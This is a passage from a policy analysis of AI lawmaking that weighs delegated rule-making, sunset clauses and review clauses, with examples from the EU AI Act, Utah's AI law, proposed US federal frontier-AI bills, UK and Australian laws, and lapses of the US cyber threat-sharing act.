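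The 69-day delay used up three-quarters of the time developers should have had. The harm was limited because the act did not let the Commission fine them for another year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to meet its duties under the act, so its refusal shows the limits of the code more than a gap in the law. A voluntary code can explain a duty, but anything in it that goes beyond the act applies only to companies that agree to it.

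### Speed, accountability and capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Delegation can make this easier, because technical rules attract less public attention than bills do and the companies often know far more than the officials. For example, AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's, according to IT之家. A regulator relying on public estimates could easily have set its compute threshold too high. It needs a legal right to see the real figures to set a sensible threshold.

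The same facts make it hard to judge a company's advice. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which is some reason to take the recommendation seriously. But nobody outside the industry can check that expectation without the rivals' figures.

Keeping the decision in the legislature does not prevent lobbying, because companies lobby legislators too, as they did over the AI Act's start dates. Companies have less to bargain over when a regulator only has the power to update one number.

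Ministers and regulators are also easier to hold to account when their powers are narrow. The Crime and Policing Bill contained a good model in its provisions on child cruelty. Ministers can add to the list of offences that put somebody on a register, but they cannot remove any offence already listed, as the *Delegated powers memorandum* explains. A similar limit on an AI power would let ministers bring new services under the law quickly but require a new act to remove existing ones. For a compute threshold, which may need to rise or fall, the statute could set a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26, and require the regulator to publish its evidence for each change.

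Parliament could give ministers somewhat wider powers if it scrutinised the resulting rules better. England and Fox propose that a committee sort statutory instruments by importance and examine the major ones in detail. MPs could then approve an instrument on condition that ministers make specified changes. This would take longer than a single vote, but members would debate actual rules instead of guessing how a future minister might use a power.

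None of this helps if the rules are never made, or are late, as the technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties were. A statute can set a deadline for the first rules and say what happens if the regulator misses it. The AI Act did this for general-purpose models by allowing the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The UK's chatbot power has no such fallback, so a minister who makes no rules only has to explain why.

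## Writing an expiry date into the law

Regulators can update the technical parts of a law, but the main duties in the statute may also turn out to be mistaken or unnecessary. A sunset clause makes legislators decide by a set date whether to keep those duties.

### The case for an expiry date

Repealing a law is usually hard because the repeal bill has to get through the same committees and chambers as any other, and the law's defenders need to stop it only once. With a sunset clause, the law's opponents have that advantage. In the US Senate, where it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate, 41 senators can block either the repeal of a permanent law or the renewal of a temporary one.

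The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. They know little about such risks at first and should know more by the time the law comes up for renewal.

An expiry date limits how long a bad law lasts, but it can also end a good one. Suppose a new law has a 40% chance of being bad, and that each year a bad law does 10 units of harm and a good one brings 10 units of benefit. The law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. By then the legislature can usually tell whether the law is bad, so it lets 70% of bad laws expire. Delay or deadlock also causes 20% of good laws to expire. The table compares the effect over the next seven years with that of a permanent law.

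| Bad laws the legislature would have repealed anyway after three years | Gain from ending bad laws | Loss of good laws | Net effect of the sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 8.4 | +11.2 |
| Half | 5.6 | 8.4 | −2.8 |

On these figures, a sunset clause is worth having if the legislature hardly ever repeals anything, but it is a mistake if the legislature corrects its errors reasonably well without one.

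Sunset clauses also win votes. If 45 members of a 100-seat chamber want a law, 40 oppose it and 15 would accept it only as a trial, a permanent version loses by 55 to 45, but a temporary one passes by 60 to 40. In 2014, the UK opposition made an expiry date a condition of its support for the rushed surveillance act.

Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies for a limited time to a limited group or area, so legislators can compare the people it covers with those it doesn't. The usual version for AI is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with an exemption from certain rules.

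Ruschemeier (2024), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, sees sandboxes as a way for regulators to learn about a technology before legislators settle the rules for it. Norway's data protection authority had tested 12 projects in its privacy sandbox by 2023, and it publishes a detailed report when a project's time in the sandbox ends. Ruschemeier warns that sandboxes should not become a licence for risky products or replace effective regulation.

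### The case against

An expiry date creates uncertainty. A company may put off an expensive change if the duty behind it could disappear in two years, and a regulator will struggle to recruit specialists for an office that may close. If a useful law expires by accident, people lose its protection, as happened in autumn 2025 with the US law on sharing information about cyber threats.

Each renewal also reopens the debate over the law. Companies with permanent lobbying staff can take part every few years, while a charity that won the first time may have moved on to other work. Legislators have little reason to object, because regular votes give the affected companies a reason to keep seeking their support.

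Temporary laws may also get less scrutiny, because a member with doubts can vote for the bill and tell critics that parliament will look at it again soon. But an expiry date does not prevent harm while the law is in force. Phone companies kept records under the UK's 2014 act for more than two years, and the act's expiry did not undo the loss of privacy.

### What the studies found

There is surprisingly little evidence on this. The most useful study covers the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* describes the research, which used several methods to examine how the Knesset makes temporary laws in practice. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all laws enacted in the first Knesset (1949 to 1951) to 15.41% in the 19th (2013 to 2015).

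Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that legislatures renew such laws almost automatically. This is encouraging for anyone who wants expiry dates to actually end laws. But the study found little connection between temporary laws and the careful experiments that the theory describes. The Knesset often made laws temporary for other reasons.

This supports part of the critics' case, since calling a law temporary evidently doesn't make legislators collect evidence. However, the finding comes from one country with a single chamber, and a high expiry rate is hard to interpret. Some laws deal with problems that go away by themselves, so their expiry doesn't show whether parliament judged them well.

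Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state sunset laws in 1976, and many other US states followed. These laws mostly set expiry dates for government agencies, which had to justify their existence to the legislature every few years. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt used about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted sunset laws with other states. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, adoption was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years.

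That is a very large effect for a rule about reviewing agencies. It amounts to about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, in a country where income per person normally grows by about 2% a year. The gains tended to taper off about five years after adoption. If nearly all of the 27% came in those first five years, the extra growth would have been almost 5 percentage points a year.

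Other explanations are possible. Many states adopted sunset laws within a few years of each other, when sharp swings in oil prices were helping some states and hurting others, and people and businesses were moving south and west. A comparison can account for these changes only if it includes enough similar states that did not adopt a sunset law.

According to the summary, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller" when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match, and some groups of states showed small or negative effects. A subset of states therefore seems to account for the largest estimates. Only four states had sunset laws for regulations, which would be closer to an expiry date in an AI law than sunset laws for agencies. Tennessee stood out among the four, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person.

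Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, another think tank, and Jones works for a technology company, Vulcan Technologies. Quandt's summary recommends stronger sunset laws. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but it would be unwise to base a policy on the 27% figure until other researchers have reproduced it.

The older record is less encouraging. By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with softer performance audits. Quandt thinks the first reviews removed the weakest agencies and the rest then learned how to survive. In this account, the laws failed because expiry was no longer a real threat. It is just as possible that legislators found most agencies worth keeping and got tired of reviewing them.

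### Utah renewed its AI law after a year

Utah has already been through one expiry date for an AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that the act required people in licensed professions, such as nurses and accountants, to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The act also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). The laboratory works much like a sandbox, in that a company can sign an agreement that lets it use AI despite a rule that might otherwise prevent it, or that reduces its fines during a trial.

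The whole act was due to expire in May 2025, after a year. On 24 February 2025, when the act had been in force for less than ten months, a senator introduced a bill to extend it. Both chambers had passed the bill by 7 March, according to the timeline in LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). The bill, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), only changed the repeal date to 1 July 2027.

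Ten months is hardly enough time to run a trial, let alone learn from one, so the first expiry date probably gave legislators little evidence. But it did mean they had to reconsider the act quickly. In the same session they passed a separate bill that limited the disclosure duty to "high-risk" interactions, such as health or financial advice (MLex, *Utah governor signs three AI transparency bills into law*, 2025). They might have done this without a deadline. Still, using separate bills for the new expiry date and the substantive changes was sensible, because a dispute over the disclosure duty could not then have stopped the extension.

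Utah legislators amended the provisions on the AI office again in 2026 but kept the July 2027 expiry date (Utah Legislature, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*, 2026). The second term is a better test than the first, because legislators will have more than three years of experience to draw on by then. They will need to decide whether to renew the provisions in the session that starts in January 2027, or call a special session.

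The repeal clause in Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) names one chapter of the state's code, which covers the office and the rules for agreements with companies. If the legislature does nothing, a company in the middle of a trial could lose the legal basis for its exemption. A sandbox therefore needs a rule for winding up trials that are still running.

### The Great American AI Act

The most important proposed expiry date for an AI law is in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire independent auditors licensed by the federal government.

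In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds this much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI systems, and their general laws, such as those on civil rights, would still apply. But it isn't always clear where development ends. A state law on chatbots might require changes to how a developer trains the underlying model, and a court would have to decide whether the draft's ban blocked that law.

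The expiry date is partly a concession to people who dislike preemption. It is also meant to force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and court rulings change, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The House Democratic Commission on AI still opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

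Three years is also a short time to test the new system. The first audits would be due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months after that. If developers waited for each deadline, Congress would have three rounds of audits by the end of the second year, when it should be starting work on a renewal.

The expiry date could also deter auditors, because a new auditing firm could count on only about two years of business. If it spent $6 million to set up and then earned $2 million a year, it would need at least a one-in-three chance of a three-year renewal to break even. If too few firms took that risk, Congress would be judging an audit system that had never worked properly.

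### Who gains if the three years run out?

DLA Piper points out that the draft's main federal duties, in its sections on transparency and audits, would also expire after three years. This greatly affects what happens if Congress passes nothing to replace them.

| What expires | Result with no successor | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption and the federal duties, as in the draft | States can enforce their own laws, but the federal transparency and audit duties are gone | States that have kept their laws; elsewhere, developers |
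| Preemption only | Federal duties continue and states can add to them | Supporters of stricter rules |
| Federal duties only | Neither level of government has these rules | Developers |

Linking the two expiry dates is fair, and it gives both sides a reason to negotiate, because developers would want to keep preemption and supporters of regulation would want to keep the audits. If only the duties expired, developers could wait for them to end instead of negotiating.

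The bargain depends on developers fearing state laws. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most advanced models, and a company that operates nationwide can't easily avoid them. New York and Illinois require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while the federal draft would normally allow 15 days, so developers would face shorter deadlines once preemption ended.

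However, the state laws could have gone out of date over the three years. Like the federal draft, they apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need only about 4 × 10^24 by the end, well below the threshold. States might also have repealed their laws or dismissed the staff who enforced them.

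The expiry could even lead to a dispute over whether the old state laws come back. Preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it, so the law should apply again once the federal act expires. But the draft bars states from "continuing in effect" any law it covers, and a developer might argue that the state legislature has to pass such a law again. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the act.

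If the law expired and nothing replaced it, developers would benefit in the short run, especially if they had spent the three years opposing a renewal of the audits. They could lose out later if states responded with stricter laws that differed from one another. The public would be worst off between the expiry and any new state laws, when there would be no federal audits and the existing state laws would have been written for older models.

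### From a three-year limit to a federal floor

The whole package has not become law. On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the Great American AI Act. It went to two House committees the same day (*US HB9925*, LegiScan, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026).

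The new bill's preemption covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists no expiry date for the preemption. The bill does put time limits on emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. Expiry dates suit these orders because an official can check every few months whether a particular danger remains.

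On 19 November Trahan proposed another change, "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That is a difficulty, but a floor would make an expiry date for preemption much less necessary because states could still respond to new dangers.

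Any bill that has not passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. The next version may well give states more room to regulate AI.

### Drafting the clause

A drafter has to decide how long the law lasts, which parts expire, what evidence legislators will have, and what happens afterwards. The following sample is for a national law that requires audits of advanced AI models and suspends similar state laws.

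> 1. Part 2 (audits) and section 20 (suspension of state audit laws) expire four years after the first audits fall due.
>
> 2. At least 15 months before the expiry date, the regulator must publish a report on what the audits cost, which serious faults they found, what developers did about those faults, and which serious incidents the audits failed to prevent.
>
> 3. After the expiry date, the regulator may still investigate and penalise earlier breaches of Part 2, and developers must keep their audit records for five years.
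>
> 4. A state law suspended by section 20 applies again from the expiry date without being re-enacted. A state may amend that law during the 12 months before the expiry date, but the amendments may not take effect before that date.

The four years run from the first audits because preparation can use up a term that starts on enactment. If the EU's AI Act, for example, had been set to expire five years after it entered into force in August 2024, its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied for three years under the original timetable. Postponing those duties to December 2027 would have cut that to 20 months.

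Four years may be too long for a rule that depends on a fast-changing measure such as computing power, but a regulator can update that number without an expiry date. The term should be longer than a company needs to recover its costs, or few companies will invest in doing the job well.

The sample leaves the rest of the act in force. Legislators should generally put an expiry date on the parts they are unsure about, such as a new audit system, but not on familiar protections. There is no good reason to vote again every few years on whether creating sexual images of someone without their consent should be illegal. Where two parts of the law form a bargain, as the audits and the suspension of state laws do here, they should expire together.

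The report has to cover the audits' failures as well as their costs, because costs are much easier to count. It is due 15 months before expiry so that legislators have time to use it in amending the law. Extending the law whenever the report is late would give a regulator that wanted to keep its powers a reason to delay the report.

Quandt recommends that a law expire unless legislators vote to renew it, with no automatic extensions, and the sample follows this advice. Automatic extension, which the AI Act uses for the Commission's delegated powers, suits a narrow power that would be disruptive to lose. If a disputed duty on companies were extended automatically, legislators who had accepted the law as a trial would have to win a vote to end it, which would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

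Paragraph 3 prevents developers from ignoring the audits in the final year in the hope that nobody can punish them later. Paragraph 4 lets states update their old laws before those laws apply again, which also gives companies up to a year's notice of the changes.

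## Requiring a review

Unlike a sunset clause, a review clause leaves the law unchanged unless someone with the power to amend it acts on the report. It therefore can't cause a useful law to lapse by accident, but legislators can ignore the review without consequences for themselves.

### What the clause has to settle

Many review clauses assign the review to the minister or department that runs the law. They know the law best, but they have reasons to judge it favourably. An outside reviewer is more likely to find fault but less likely to have the necessary information, so the clause should give that reviewer a right to obtain it.

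The reviewer also needs criteria for judging the law. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that advises the UK government, says in *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) that a review should ask whether the law achieved its original aims, whether it had unintended effects, whether the case for it still holds, and whether something other than regulation would now work better.

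Answering most of these questions requires data from before the law started, which are hard to reconstruct later. The clause should therefore specify who must start collecting data early.

The timing of a review is a compromise, because after one year there will be little evidence to assess, and after ten the review may come too late to be useful. The European Commission's guidelines for its own staff call for at least three full years of data before a full evaluation.

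Finally, the clause can require someone to respond to the review. Few clauses do, although a duty to respond publicly within a few months would add little work.

### How many reviews are done on time

The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016. Of 85 reviews, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, or 16 months for full evaluations, and the Commission rarely explained the delays.

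The auditors were less critical of the reviews' contents. Of 88 completed reviews, 79 gave a clear outcome or set out the Commission's next steps. But legislators seldom responded quickly. Of 77 reports, the Parliament reacted to 17 within six months and the Council to 27. Members may have used some of the others later, so these figures probably understate the reviews' influence.

In one case the Commission ignored its own review. In November 2013 it acknowledged that laboratory tests might not reflect what cars emit on the road. Its impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law, published two months later, did not take that finding into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal over carmakers cheating in emissions tests broke in September 2015. Acting on the review might not have exposed the cheating, but it would have given legislators reason to distrust the tests nearly two years earlier.

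The UK record is no better. Since 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a review clause or explain why one is not appropriate. A review is normally due within five years. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended* (2021), departments completed 72% of required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018 but less than 40% over the next two years, partly because of the pandemic. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, has also criticised the missed reviews, according to the committee's *RPC Corporate Report 2023* (2023).

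Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that an official watchdog found the environment department had failed to complete 49 of its 56 required reviews on time. The other seven were not yet due.

Publicity has helped reduce the backlog of overdue reviews. In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee started reporting on each department's overdue reviews and pressing senior officials for dates. By July the transport department had completed 26 of its 36, according to the committee's *Update on progress against departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The number overdue across government fell from over 80 in April to 47 in December.

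The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) shows that the number of overdue reviews was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews had become overdue while departments worked on the old ones. By then the environment department had drafted its last overdue review. The technology department had missed its own April deadline and had four outstanding. It had also dropped a review from the list because new legislation had come in.

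In *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, Gibson and Kenche (2023) attribute this to governments giving regulation less attention and fewer resources than tax and spending, and giving even lower priority to reviewing old regulations. Gibson has a stake in the subject because he chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, but the figures support their explanation.

These UK figures cover only regulations made by ministers. An AI act passed by Parliament would need its own review clause. The figures also show whether a review exists, but not whether anyone changed a rule because of it.

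### The AI Act's review duties

The EU's AI Act has an unusually full set of review duties in a single article. The 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties did not change that article. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| What the Commission must review | How often | First due |
|---|---|---|
| The banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | Every year | August 2025 |
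| The broad areas that high-risk uses fall into, the transparency duties and the system of supervision | Every four years | 2 August 2028 |
| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years | 2 August 2028 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Every three years | 2 August 2028 |
| The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI | Once | 2 August 2028 |
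| The whole act | Every four years | 2 August 2029 |
| Enforcement | Once | 2 August 2031 |

Only the yearly review has come due so far. The first was due in August 2025, and the Commission adopted the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. A second assessment is due in 2026.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on talks with national governments, a public consultation with 547 responses, and a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The database listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or came under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents to see whether the act's bans and high-risk list covered them.

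This was a reasonable method with weak data. The database collects incidents automatically, mostly from news reports, and its summaries were often too short for officials to classify a case. The Commission therefore avoided giving precise proportions. The data were also almost a year old when the report appeared.

Most governments saw no need to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the high-risk duties had not started. The Commission flagged several subjects for monitoring, including AI companions and chatbots that offer mental health support. The only possible gap it found that needed more than monitoring was the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

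Parliament and the Council of the European Union had agreed to ban such systems 13 days earlier. Council papers show that Spain had proposed a new ban during the talks on postponement, and that Belgium supported the ban's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. The yearly review, which was meant to alert legislators to gaps like this one, came too late to do so.

Some of the work did reach them in time. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026, during negotiations, the Commission told a member of the Parliament by letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law, also refers to the duty to keep the bans under review. The short letter was probably more useful than the 18-page report, which was sent after negotiations had ended.

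### Reopened three years early

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, three years before the first evaluation of the whole act was due. A review clause does not stop legislators from changing a law sooner, but the amendment went against the Commission's own principle of "evaluate first", under which officials should examine how a law is working before they prepare changes to it.

The Commission had a fair excuse for not evaluating the high-risk duties, because they had not yet begun to apply. It was also obvious without an evaluation that the technical standards were missing. But the duty to ensure that staff understand AI had applied since February 2025, and legislators weakened it based mainly on what businesses and other interested parties had told them. A short review could have checked those complaints against what companies had done.

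Legislators postponed the start dates but not the later reviews, so the Commission will have much less experience of the rules to assess.

| Review | High-risk duties | Experience under the old dates | Experience now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, August 2028 | Stand-alone systems | 24 months | 8 months |
| Supervision, August 2028 | Systems in products | 12 months | None |
| Whole act, August 2029 | Stand-alone systems | 36 months | 20 months |
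| Whole act, August 2029 | Systems in products | 24 months | 12 months |

The original date for the main evaluation allowed just enough time to meet the three-year guideline for stand-alone systems. Now no evaluation of the whole act can meet that guideline until the second one, due in August 2033, twelve years after the Commission proposed the act. The separate report on enforcement, due in 2031, may fill some of the gap.

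The Commission wants more evidence before deciding whether to treat mental health chatbots as high-risk, and it expects to collect much of that evidence once the high-risk duties apply. Postponing a duty therefore also postpones what legislators can learn from it. Anyone moving a start date should check which reviews depend on it, and either move those reviews too or call them interim reports.

### Online safety in the UK and Australia

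| | UK Online Safety Act | Australia's social media minimum age law |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The responsible minister | An independent reviewer chosen by the minister |
| Timing | Two to five years after the last of the act's main duties comes into force | Within two years of the main duty's start, so by December 2027 |
| Repeated | No | No |
| Duty to act on the findings | None | None |

Both clauses count from the time the duties start, which avoids the problem with the AI Act. But the UK version counts from the start of the last of the main duties, so if ministers bring one duty into force late, the review of all the others can be delayed too.

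The UK act also requires Ofcom to report on narrower subjects, such as age checks, app stores and how independent researchers could get data from online platforms. Ofcom published the report on researchers' access in July 2025, a few weeks after the Data (Use and Access) Act gave ministers a power to require such access. Legislators had also acted before the review was published in the case of the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. The published Ofcom report therefore did not persuade Parliament, but this is not necessarily a failure, because work on a review can influence ministers before publication.

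Australia's reviewer will have a harder question to answer, because any effect on children's sleep, mood or friendships may take years to appear, and other things in their lives will change too. The online safety regulator has arranged a separate evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. The evaluation's findings will probably matter more than the wording of the review clause. Two years is a short time for measuring effects on health, and the law does not require a second review.

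### The review of Australia's encryption law

Australia's Parliament passed its 2018 encryption law in a hurry, on the understanding that a committee would review it afterwards. The committee on intelligence and security began straight away and reported on time, in April 2019. Four months was too short to learn how the powers were working, and the committee asked James Renwick, the official who then monitored national security laws, to examine the act in detail.

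Renwick reported in June 2020. He accepted that police and intelligence agencies needed the powers but wanted a tribunal, with access to technical experts, to approve the compulsory orders. The committee completed its own full review in December 2021, three years after the law passed. It too concluded that the agencies still needed the powers, found that some of the industry's worst fears had not come true, and recommended further safeguards.

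The main proposal for independent approval was not adopted. The Labor Party had given up its amendments in 2018 in return for a later review of the law. In December 2019 it introduced a bill to require a judge's approval, but the bill never became law. Labor won the May 2022 election and did not make the change in its first term.

The review produced a careful, independent public account of the law, which Parliament had lacked when it voted, but it did not change who approves the orders. By the time the reviewers had finished, the agencies were used to the powers and the political pressure had gone.

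### Do reviews let legislators put off hard choices?

The Australian case supports the complaint that a promised review makes it easier to vote for a bill with a known fault. The UK's dispute over AI and copyright supports it too. The Lords settled for reports, which ministers delivered on the last permitted day, and the law did not change.

The complaint is weaker where legislators really lack the facts. Nobody in 2024 could have known whether keeping children off social media would improve their health, so Parliament may learn something it needs from a review of that law. But whether a judge should approve an order to a technology company is largely a question of principle. Members had heard the main arguments by December 2018, and a later report could add only a little.

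If supporters of a proposed review can't name a finding that would make them change the law, they are probably using the review to avoid a decision. Even then, going without the review may be no better. Australia's opposition had already decided to let the bill through before the summer, so without the review Parliament might have passed the same law and learned less about it.

### Reviews triggered by events

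A review every four years looks slow for AI, and the response to a problem can take much longer than the schedule suggests, because the review may be late and a new law takes time. The table gives estimates of how long the EU would take to respond to a problem that appears at a random moment. The estimates use the average delay of 16 months that the auditors found for full evaluations, the delay of about ten months to the first yearly AI report, and the average of 17 months for an EU law agreed at first reading.

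| Type of review | Average wait until the review is due | Delay in the review | New law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four years | 24 months | 16 months | 17 months | 57 months |
| Every year | 6 months | 10 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Triggered by the problem and due in six months, on time | 6 months | None | 17 months | 23 months |
| Triggered by the problem and due in six months, but late | 6 months | 10 months | 17 months | 33 months |

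Triggering a review saves a lot of time compared with a four-year cycle, but none compared with a yearly review if the triggered review is as late as the Commission's first report was. The last stage, making the change, is shorter where the Commission can do it alone, as it can with the list of high-risk uses.

Laws on other dangerous industries already require reviews after certain events. Under the EU's Seveso III directive on major accidents involving chemicals, the operator of a high-hazard site must review its safety report at least every five years, and after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it. Combining fixed dates with triggering events suits AI well, because scheduled reviews catch slow changes that no single event would reveal.

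AI law has so far used triggers mainly for individual models. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that it suspects poses a serious risk, and the Commission can then investigate the model. No similar trigger requires a review of the act itself. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary" in the light of new technology, but it decides when they are necessary and has no deadline.

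The EU already gathers information that a triggered review could use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a survey of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the act's advisory forum, and that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A trigger would turn some of this monitoring into a public report with a due date.

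Choosing what should trigger a review is difficult. The OECD database recorded about 220 incidents a month over the period the Commission studied, so a clause triggered by "any AI incident" would mean a permanent review. A narrower clause could name incidents that cause deaths or disable essential services. But the review would start only after the harm, and companies might become less willing to report incidents if each report could lead to stricter rules.

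A capability trigger could start a review earlier. For example, a review could fall due when a government testing body finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Developers and officials would argue about whether a model had passed the test, so the clause should name the body that decides. It could also limit triggered reviews to one a year so that a run of similar incidents does not overwhelm the reviewers.

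US transport law has a good remedy for reviews that nobody acts on. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot impose them. When it sends one to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. Under a similar duty in an AI act, ministers could disagree with a review but would have to give their reasons while people still remembered the incident.

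## When an expiring law comes up for renewal

If legislators don't renew a law before its expiry date, it ends. Four technology laws lapsed this way in 2025 and 2026: two in the United States, one in the EU and one in France. Most of the legislators involved wanted some version of these laws to continue.

### The US law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily tell the government and each other about cyberattacks, for example by passing on the address of a malicious website. The act protects companies from lawsuits over what they share, and exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the information from public records requests. According to Lawfare (2025), Congress added an expiry date because members had serious concerns about these powers. The main concern was privacy (CRS, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act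 of 2015*, 2026).

The table's information on the lapses comes from DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The House vote comes from Friedman's *House passes continuing resolution with extension for major cyber info-sharing law* (2025), and the Senate vote from Friedman's *Senate advances short-term CISA 2015, cyber grant program reauthorizations through continuing resolution* (2025).

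| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | House votes 217–212 for a stopgap funding bill that would extend the act to 21 November |
| 30 September 2025 | Act expires as the government shuts down for lack of funding |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026, after a 60–40 vote in the Senate |
| 30 January 2026 | Act expires again at the start of a partial shutdown |
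| 3 February 2026 | A spending act revives it until 30 September |
| September 2026 | Another stopgap extends it to 11 December |

Few members of Congress oppose the act. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it until 2035, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has two bipartisan bills that would do the same. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters says Paul has confused the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials. Paul objects to the agency's past work on disinformation.

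Supporters have therefore relied on stopgap funding bills, so the act has expired whenever the funding did. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. The House version contains one but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The act will lapse for a third time unless Congress passes that bill or another extension by 11 December.

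CyberScoop's opinion article *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) claimed that the number of threat indicators shared through formal channels fell by more than 70% within weeks of the first lapse. Michael Centrella, who wrote the article, works for a cybersecurity company. He attributed the figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners but named none of them.

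The best official data come from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, counts what participants shared through the government's automated system.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
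| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The act was in force throughout these years, but sharing still fell by 92% in 2022 because one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped contributing. Sharing rose almost tenfold in 2024, mainly because one company joined. Even if the 70% figure is right, it could be the result of one large contributor leaving.

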